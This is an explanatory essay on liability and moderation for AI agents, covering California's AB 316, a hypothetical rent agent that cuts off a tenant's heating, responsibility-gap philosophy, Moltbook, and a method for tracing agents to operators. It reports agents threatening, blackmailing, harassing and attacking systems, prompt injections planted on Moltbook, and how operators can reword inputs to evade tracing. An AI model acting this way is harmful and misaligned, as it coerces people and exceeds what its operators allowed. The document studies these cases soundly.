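In *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the bill forbids, and cited Air Canada's chatbot case as an example of a failed attempt. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without the statute. A German court reached the same result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

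No court seems to have applied AB 316 yet. LASST invokes it in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a judge may apply it there.

The foreseeability defence matters more. AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but they can often use the same facts to argue that nobody could have known what it would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), warned that machine-learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee. So the more erratic an agent is, the better its operator's remaining defence may be. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every detail, and defendants will find it harder to call an agent's threats unforeseeable as more people report them.

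AB 316 also doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. The customer still has to prove every element of an ordinary claim, such as negligence.

### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin, had already worked out a theory that supports rules like this one in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that a firm might give a person's work to a program and so escape the many laws that make liability depend on intent, because AI programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do.

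Ayres and Balkin would close the loophole with two methods that the law already applies to people and companies. One is to *ascribe* an intention, as the law does with oblique intent. The other is an *objective standard*, such as the reasonable care that negligence law requires regardless of what the defendant was thinking. They would have courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and require reasonable care from the people who design, host or use it. A business couldn't lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an agent.

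Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law often considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can't convict someone of making threats without showing that the speaker had some awareness that others would find the words threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what counts as a threat. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

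That is right about the program, but the person running it can be frightened into silence. If a campaigner writes posts criticizing a senator, the senator has to prove actual malice to win a defamation suit, but if the campaigner's agent writes and publishes them, Ayres and Balkin's rule seems to require only carelessness. They would keep the ordinary rules for a human who reads the output and decides to publish it. The stricter rule would fall on operators who, like MJ Rathbun's, let an agent publish posts without reading them. This is sensible because it gives operators a reason to read the posts.

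The theory's rule doesn't depend on its claim that AI programs lack intentions. Someone who thinks Claude really intended to blackmail Kyle Johnson can still accept the rule, because a court applying it only has to examine what the humans did.

### One claim under three rules

Suppose a landlord near Lake Tahoe uses a language model agent to collect rent and control the heating in his apartments. He tells it to collect all overdue rent by the end of January. The agent turns off the heating of a tenant who owes $900 and tells her it will come back on when she pays. A pipe freezes and bursts, ruining her belongings, and she is hospitalized with pneumonia. She has $80,000 in medical bills, lost wages and damaged property, and a jury values her pain and distress at $120,000.

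The landlord is the operator. He subscribes to a platform that sells and hosts the agent, and the platform licenses the model from its developer.

In a *negligence* claim, the tenant has to prove that each defendant was careless. Suppose the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the landlord, who never checked what the agent was doing. It puts 25 per cent on the developer, which had seen the model make threats in tests and told nobody, and 15 per cent on the platform, which let the agent turn off heating without asking a human. The landlord owes $120,000, the developer $50,000 and the platform $30,000.

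These shares matter most when a defendant can't pay. In California, each careless defendant may have to pay all of the tenant's financial losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. If the landlord is bankrupt and uninsured, the tenant can collect $128,000 from the other two defendants and loses $72,000.

*Product liability* requires her to show that the product was defective, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. In California, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the supplier may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The platform sold the agent and the developer supplied a component, so they could both be liable if the defect is in the model. The landlord only used the agent, so she still needs a negligence claim against him.

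Under full *strict liability*, the tenant has to prove only that the agent caused the harm, not that there was carelessness or a defect. The table assumes a law that imposes this liability on developers.

| Rule | All three careless, and the model defective | Nobody careless, but the model defective | Nobody careless and no defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Landlord $120,000, developer $50,000, platform $30,000 | Tenant bears the $200,000 | Tenant bears the $200,000 |
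| Product liability, with a negligence claim against the landlord | Landlord $120,000, developer and platform $80,000 between them | Developer and platform $200,000 between them | Tenant bears the $200,000 |
| Strict liability for developers | Developer $200,000, less anything it can recover from the others | Developer $200,000, less anything it can recover from the platform | Developer $200,000 |

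If the developer can recover the other parties' shares, it may end up paying the same $50,000 under strict liability as under negligence. But it would have to collect the landlord's $120,000 share itself, and would bear that loss if he were bankrupt. Strict liability also changes who pays for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

AB 316 wouldn't change any of the amounts in the table. It would only stop the landlord from arguing that he owes nothing because the agent turned off the heating by itself.

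Strict liability for developers is attractive because the developer, unlike the tenant, can inspect the model. It works less well if the landlord pays nothing, since he chose to let a rent-collection agent control the heating. It could also discourage useful systems, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but earn only part of the benefit. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly fits existing liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties. An agent built by three companies is a complex system, so his argument allows for special rules in this case.

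### When the design is at fault

American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, so product liability mostly did not apply to it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known recent exception. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

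In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas or expressions within it. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the design claims, which can succeed even if no one at the company meant to harm users.

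Conway also allowed claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* warns that such rulings could bring the whole AI supply chain into court. But *Garcia* settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or how much of the blame belonged to Google.

The distinction between design and expression helps the tenant, because her complaint is that the agent could turn off the heating without a human's approval, which is a feature of the product. The furniture-shop customer would find the distinction harder to use, because the words of an email harmed him. He would have to argue that a debt-collection agent needs a filter for threats or a human review step, and that leaving these out is a design defect.

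AI companies dispute that their chatbots are products. In a group of cases against OpenAI, the company called ChatGPT a "software based service", which could decide those cases if a court agrees, according to the National Law Review. Plaintiffs can guard against such a ruling by pleading negligence as well as strict product liability. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, the plaintiff alleges defective design and failure to warn under both theories.

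The European Union has largely settled the matter by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can bring them under the new ones.

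If the landlord's flats were in Germany, the tenant could claim for her illness and her ruined belongings without proving that anyone was careless. She would have to prove a defect, but a court could order the companies to disclose evidence, and could presume the defect if technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The landlord's mistakes wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed her, though the manufacturer could claim some of the money back from him.

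The directive would do little in most of the cases discussed so far. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover the damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation or a supplier's loss from an agent's lies about prices. It also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which may protect the developers of a framework such as OpenClaw. A company that builds the framework into a commercial product takes on the liability.

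### What goes missing when intent does

The tenant can recover all her losses without proving intent, but some other remedies depend on it. California forbids landlords to cut off a tenant's heating with the intent to end the tenancy, and sets a daily penalty for doing so. The Lake Tahoe landlord had no such intent, and the agent was apparently trying to get the rent paid, so the tenant probably would not get the penalty.

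Criminal prosecution has the same difficulty, because AB 316 applies only to civil cases and hacking laws still require a human with a guilty state of mind. Ayres and Balkin propose reasonableness as the standard even where the law now requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, but their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are civil. If a state applied the same approach to crimes, it could convict a programmer of an offence that requires purpose when the programmer was only careless, which would be unjust.

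A Texas AI law that took effect on the same day as AB 316 makes liability depend on intent. The state has to show that a company developed or deployed an AI system with a forbidden aim, such as inciting people to harm themselves. Lawmakers can use such a law to express strong condemnation, but it wouldn't apply to the landlord, the platform or the developer.

*Punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, require a worse state of mind than ordinary liability does, but not necessarily intent to harm. California allows them for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Suppose a senior manager at the platform had read about two earlier heating cut-offs and left the feature on to keep customers. A jury might add several hundred thousand dollars to the tenant's $200,000, even though nobody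 wanted her to fall ill. Product design cases can lead to such awards. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes March 2026 verdicts against Meta, including a $6 million award, half of it punitive.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would allow punitive damages without malice in some cases. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he points out that no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, and no insurer could cover it, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards is too weak a deterrent. He would award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. The economic rationale is good, but a jury would have to put a dollar value on a disaster that didn't happen.

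Intent affects both who can pay and how much they owe. In California, the law as well as the insurance policy excludes coverage for intended harm, which may make it harder for the tenant to collect. But someone who intended the harm also can't reduce their share by blaming people who were only negligent. If the platform had meant to hurt her, she could collect the whole $200,000 from it, even with the landlord bankrupt.

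A finding of carelessness doesn't guarantee that insurance will cover the harm either. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that insurers face difficulty because opaque, unpredictable models make foreseeability and causation hard to judge. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI, which might leave an operator with no cover at all.

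### Is anyone left to blame?

Philosophers were arguing about this before language models existed. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* for machines that learn. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has that control, so sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

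Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers didn't choose the target and may have warned that the aircraft could make its own choices. Its commanding officer didn't order the attack. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

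Matthias sets the standard of control too high. A man who lets a tiger loose in a shopping centre can't predict whom it will bite, but we can blame him for the bite. Similarly, OpenAI didn't have to predict an attack on Hugging Face in order to monitor its agents. Being unable to predict what an agent will do is often a reason to restrict it or not to run it at all, and someone who ignores that reason is to blame.

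In a related reply to Sparrow in 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society has to decide how much risk of failure to tolerate. If a weapon meets a justified standard and everyone has done their job, an accidental killing may be nobody's fault. That is sad, but we already accept it when a well-built bridge collapses in an unprecedented storm. Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), argues that there are many ways to hold someone responsible besides punishment, such as demanding an explanation or requiring them to change. Some of these responses are available even when nobody deserves to suffer.

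These replies are convincing for most carelessly deployed agents. They are less satisfying for Sparrow's bomber, because the killing looks deliberate even if no human intended it. They are also less satisfying in the tenant's case. We can blame the landlord for failing to supervise the agent, but that doesn't seem to account for why the message telling the tenant to pay if she wants heat seems cruel, when nobody meant to be cruel to her.

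John Danaher named this mismatch in "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016). When something causes serious harm, people want to find a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As machines cause more harm, people will more often fail to find one, because the machine isn't a fit target and the humans involved didn't do anything bad enough. Danaher warned that people may punish a scapegoat instead. In the Hugging Face case, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would be convenient scapegoats because they made an identifiable decision, but others chose how to contain and monitor the agents.

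Steven Kraaijeveld answered in 2020 that the desire for retribution may not deserve this much respect. If it comes from evolved instincts that don't reflect what anyone deserves, leaving it unsatisfied isn't an injustice. That may be correct, but a court still has to deal with angry victims who don't share his view. Compensation won't satisfy all of them, and a trial may help more because witnesses have to explain in public what they knew. A settlement usually prevents such testimony, as it did in *Garcia*.

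So people do feel the retribution gap, but that isn't a good reason to invent an intention. If the landlord was careless and a court calls him malicious to satisfy the public, it punishes him for something he didn't do.

### What current law leaves uncovered

The Trump administration has made these questions more urgent by relying on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". In the same article, Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

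AB 316 leaves in place several limits that protect developers. A victim may never learn which model an agent was running, and a developer can argue that the operator's instructions caused the harm. Negligence claims require evidence of what a careful developer would have done, which Mark Walters failed to provide in his case against OpenAI. Negligence and product liability usually don't cover strangers who have lost only money, so a supplier cheated by an agent may have no claim against the model's developer.

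Lawmakers have proposed different ways to fill the gap, and none of the following bills has become law:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems across the United States. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent.
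- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes criminal and civil liability for developers that fail to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack.

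Trahan's approach would help the Lake Tahoe tenant most, because she could claim compensation from the developer without finding out who had been careless. The Hawley–Murphy bill goes furthest in criminal law. Its phrase "should have known" sets a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Negligence is a reasonable standard for compensation, but prison for failing to notice a risk is hard to justify unless the failure was extreme.

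The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a narrower model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. It also includes a broader version of AB 316's rule, which would bar developers from arguing in their defence that a model acted unexpectedly or appeared to have intentions. The bill wouldn't change the tenant's position, because one case of pneumonia isn't catastrophic harm.

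All these rules require a defendant whom the victim can find. Srinivasan (2026) points out that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. She wants lawmakers to require records that make an agent's actions traceable. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that compares agents with older legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute or replace, whereas an agent may act without any identifiable person behind it. If the tenant can't find out who was running the agent that turned off her heating, a rule that makes its operator liable won't help her.

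## Moltbook: moderating accounts when nobody knows who is writing

A moderator often has to act the same day, while a court can wait months for lawyers to find out who was running an agent. On Moltbook, a forum for agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, moderators couldn't even be sure that an agent had written a given post. Agents could post, comment and vote in Reddit-style communities, and humans were only supposed to watch.

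More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. There was also a great deal of spam, including 118 identical posts that read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". Karma is a score based on upvotes, so whoever was behind these posts probably cared more about getting upvotes than about the hostile message. The Simula Research Laboratory found prompt injections, planted to hijack agents that read them, in 2.6 per cent of the content it studied. Four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on 5 February.

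Within days of the launch, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, and it contained keys that would let a stranger post as any agent. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a post.

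### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to use timing to distinguish agents posting on their own from those prompted by their owners. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, and the site's instructions had them check in at intervals of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps telling it to post should be irregular. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

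Suppose one account leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours. Both sets of gaps average four hours, but the first account scores about 0.16 and the second about 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

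Of the Moltbook accounts that posted at least five times, 54.8 per cent were classed as "human-influenced". The figure leaves out the 82 per cent of accounts that posted fewer than five times. The label covers both a person who types the post and an owner who tells a real agent to post something now, so 54.8 per cent is not the share of Moltbook's activity produced by humans posing as agents.

Irregular timing doesn't always come from a human either. An agent that wakes every four hours but doesn't post every time will leave uneven gaps. Outages also distort the score. An agent that posted 22 times, exactly four hours apart except for one three-day break, would score about 2 unless the calculation left out the break. Moltbook had such a break when the security failure took it offline from 31 January to 3 February.

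Li had no sample of posts whose origin was known, so the shutdown served as the main test of the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that humans were logging back in. But Li also reports that regular accounts rose from 9.2 to 47.9 per cent of those active after the restart, and explains this by saying that scheduled agents came back before their owners did. These explanations conflict. The site had also reset every agent's key, so even a scheduled agent needed its owner's help to return. (The study puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although its own dates give about 68.)

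The anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43 per cent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards. Li infers that they had depended on human effort, though people and agents could also have moved on to other subjects. Li acknowledges that even if a human did prompt a manifesto, the method can't distinguish malicious manipulation from testing or artistic performance.

Other researchers have made different assumptions about who was writing. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and treated the site as populated only by AI. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) doesn't assume that every account was non-human. The busiest account in its data made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. Software must have been doing the posting, but we can't tell from the rate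 who wanted the posts.

Moltbook later added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person. A human can pass by giving the puzzle to a model, and a correct solution doesn't show who decided what to post.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Meta cancelled every agent's key and required human verification to renew it, according to a summary on the blog mjtsai. The site is still running, and in June it claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which humans had verified about 207,000.

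### What a moderator can see

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a post | Everyone | Whether it contains threats, spam or planted instructions |
| The timing of posts | The site, and often the public | Whether software is posting, and whether several accounts act together |
| Links between accounts, such as a shared owner | The site | Whether one person controls them |
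| System prompt and memory files | The operator, and the model's host as they pass through | What standing instructions the agent had |
| The operator's messages | The operator, and usually the model's host | Whether anyone asked for the post |
| The model | The operator and the host | Whose training may have contributed |

Most of the evidence about intent is in the last three rows, which a moderator normally can't see. Suppose three agents publish the same manifesto against humanity. The first agent's owner asked for it, the second's owner wrote "you despise humans" in its persona file, and the third agent picked up the idea from other posts. A moderator who sees only the posts can't tell these cases apart.

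Li's results give little support for using style to guess who is writing. Promotional wording and similar markers were no more common among irregular accounts than among regular ones. The kind of person who owned an account didn't predict its timing either.

### Rules about conduct, deception and malice

A site can base its rules on what an account does, whether it misleads people about who is behind it, or what someone intended by its actions.

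| What the rule judges | Example | What a moderator must establish | Does it work without knowing the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No flooding, threats or planted instructions | What the account did | Yes |
| Deception about identity | No undisclosed bots or invented life stories | Whether software wrote the posts, or whether "different" accounts share an owner | Often, if something gives the account away |
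| Malicious intent | No posting in order to harm someone | What a particular human wanted | Rarely |

Rules about what accounts do suit Moltbook best. *No Agent's Land*, a study of attacks on the site, argues that these attacks matter whether an autonomous agent or a human delivers them. A planted instruction can lead an agent to give away a password no matter who wrote it.

GitHub's conduct rules control volume by prohibiting spam and excessive automated bulk activity, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks websites' terms. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, June 2026) describes how project maintainers can limit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A limit on numbers wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun, though, because its attack on Scott Shambaugh was a single post. A site also needs a rule against harassment, and it can define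 harassment by what was done to the target, without having to determine the author's intent.

Moderators can sometimes infer a purpose from conduct alone. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook tended to comment on new posts with few upvotes, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Somebody had evidently set them up to flood the site. Li suspects a single controller, though the comments varied enough that there may have been several. The pattern doesn't show whether the aim was fraud, a prank or a test, but a moderator can stop the flood without knowing which it was.

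### The University of Zurich's bots

A University of Zurich team that ran AI bots on Reddit explained its intent afterwards. From November 2024 to March 2025, the bots argued with people on r/changemyview, a forum whose users invite others to change their minds. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. The bots' personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*).

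The researchers said that they had ethics approval, that they were studying the threat from persuasive AI, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they also reviewed the comments before posting them, so the agents did what their operators wanted. The researchers intended the deception as a means to their results, even if they wished nobody any harm. Despite the review, one bot argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, The Decoder reports.

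The forum's rule prohibited undisclosed bots, so the researchers' motives made no difference. Under a rule that required malice, the moderators would have had to judge whether those motives were sincere, and they probably were. Reddit banned all the accounts, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The bots' claims about themselves were "manifestly untrue", as a moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) pointed out, and they would have been equally untrue if a scammer had been running the bots.

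The researchers' intentions mattered more to their university, which had to decide whether they had behaved properly. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university promised an investigation and that the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft paper left out their names, but Reddit and the moderators knew the institution and could complain to it. Nobody on Moltbook had a similar institution to complain to about an anonymous manifesto.

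The case also shows how much a deception rule depends on detection. Users didn't notice the bots for four months, and the moderators found out only because the researchers wrote to them after collecting the data. A moderator can apply such a rule without knowing who runs an account, but has to know that a machine is writing. On Moltbook, a moderator who wants to keep people out has to prove instead that a human is writing.

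### A human behind every account

GitHub can't realistically ban agents, which drafted more than 40 per cent of the pull requests opened there in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Instead, it ties each account to a person. A bot may not register an account, and under GitHub's terms the user alone is responsible for anything that happens while using it.

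GitHub also allows *machine accounts*, which only perform automated tasks. A human has to register each one, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions, even if several people direct it. The terms allow one free machine account in addition to a free personal one (ConductAtlas, 2026).

Under this rule, GitHub can act against an account without deciding whether its owner wanted the harm. But an email address doesn't identify anyone. Rathbun's operator remained anonymous, and the people who complained could only hope that whoever was in charge would read their complaints.

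Moltbook adopted a similar rule after Meta bought it. The earlier terms made the agents responsible for their own posts, according to Digital Today, so no person could be held to them. The new terms, quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, make users solely responsible for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". This establishes who is accountable to the site, but it isn't evidence that the owner intended what the agent did.

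### Which sanction, and against whom

Deleting a harmful post helps readers regardless of who intended it, and a mistaken deletion is usually easy to undo. But deletion doesn't prevent the next harmful post, and on a forum for agents it may also come too late, because an agent that has read a planted instruction may have copied it into its memory, where the site can't delete it.

Suspending the account also stops further posts from it. If the intent came from the operator, the operator can open another account, which was easy on Moltbook when a short program could register thousands of agents. If it came from a persona file, the owner can load the same file into a new agent. If a stranger stole the agent's key, the owner did nothing wrong, so the site should restore the account once it has replaced the key.

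*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that people who appeal often end up dealing with more AI. A mistaken suspension can harm a business, which may depend on its agent's account for customer orders, so pausing the account while a person reviews the case is a better first response than permanent deletion.

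Sanctions against the *operator* cover every account that person controls. They work well against someone who wanted the harm and keeps opening new accounts, and they make sense against someone who ignores repeated warnings. They are too harsh for an owner whose agent followed a stranger's planted text a single time. Moltbook owners have 88 agents on average, so one ban could also remove dozens of agents that had done nothing wrong. Evidence of intent is most useful to a site when it is deciding whether to impose these sanctions, because a deliberate harasser will probably try again, while a careless owner may only need to correct a file.

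The company that supplies the model can close the operator's *customer account*. That stops the operator's agents on every website, provided they all use that company's models. Anthropic did this to the espionage group that misused Claude. But Rathbun's operator already used models from several companies and could have carried on with the others. A forum can't close a customer account itself, and it usually doesn't know which company to ask.

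Acting against the *model* is justified only if the tendency to do harm comes from the model itself. A forum might suspect this if agents with many unrelated owners and ordinary persona files all began threatening people, and the owners confirmed they used the same model. The developer could then retrain it. If the harm came from one owner's instructions, withdrawing the model would disrupt thousands of other customers.

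### Tracing an agent to its owner

A forum can see the posts but not the customer account behind the model. The company running the model can see the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to connect the two, which works like marking a banknote:

1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. This could be a made-up reference code such as "RMA-7T4Q19".
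2. The agent passes the content to its model, so it appears in the model company's logs.
3. The investigator tells each participating company what to look for and roughly when the agent read it.
4. Each company searches its own logs for that period and gets a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them.
5. The company can warn or suspend the operator itself, or pass the result to the investigator.

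On Moltbook, a code in a public comment would appear in the logs of every agent that read the thread, so the site would have to show the code only to the suspect account. It could do this because agents fetch posts through the site's own interface, which also records when they fetch them.

A random code is very accurate if it reaches the model intact. In the paper's tests, a simple search found every code that did. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can have incoming text reworded. For such cases the researchers mark the content with a combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and topic, and use a classifier to look for that combination. With five properties per item, they measured:

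| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web browsing | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even the 1.5 per cent error rate is high for a large company. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search period, about 150 innocent ones will match along with the guilty one. A stricter version that requires six of nine properties to match would reduce this to about 20, but it finds only 79 per cent of marked conversations. A second round with fresh markings would help more. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only two or three of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times, and the method would still find the right one about 93 per cent of the time.

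The tests may also overstate how well the method works. The conversations were synthetic, and in the web and hacking tests the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to detect. An operator who knows the list of possible properties and rewrites incoming messages to remove them can cut detection in conversations to 19 per cent, although the rewriting tends to damage information the agent needs. The method can't trace a model running on the operator's own computers. It also can't trace a person who types posts by hand, because there is no model session to find.

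The loss of anonymity is a serious objection to searching for the person behind an agent. The same search that finds a harasser would find a dissident who uses an agent to publish criticism of a government. Companies would also have to keep logs of what their customers' agents read, and each search would scan the sessions of people nobody suspects.

*Who Owns This Agent?* answers part of this. Under its proposal, operators don't have to register or display their identity, the search happens inside the model company, and the investigator doesn't see unrelated sessions. The researchers also want companies to check who is asking, keep a record of each request and review matches before acting on them. This approach is less intrusive than making every agent show its owner's name, but it offers little protection in a country where the government decides who counts as an authorised investigator.

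A sensible limit would be to let a forum ask the model company to warn or suspend an operator, but to require a court order before the company reveals the operator's name. That would be enough for most cases in which no human wanted the harm. For instance, the model company could have warned the furniture-shop owner that morning about her agent's threats, before the customer's lawyer called.
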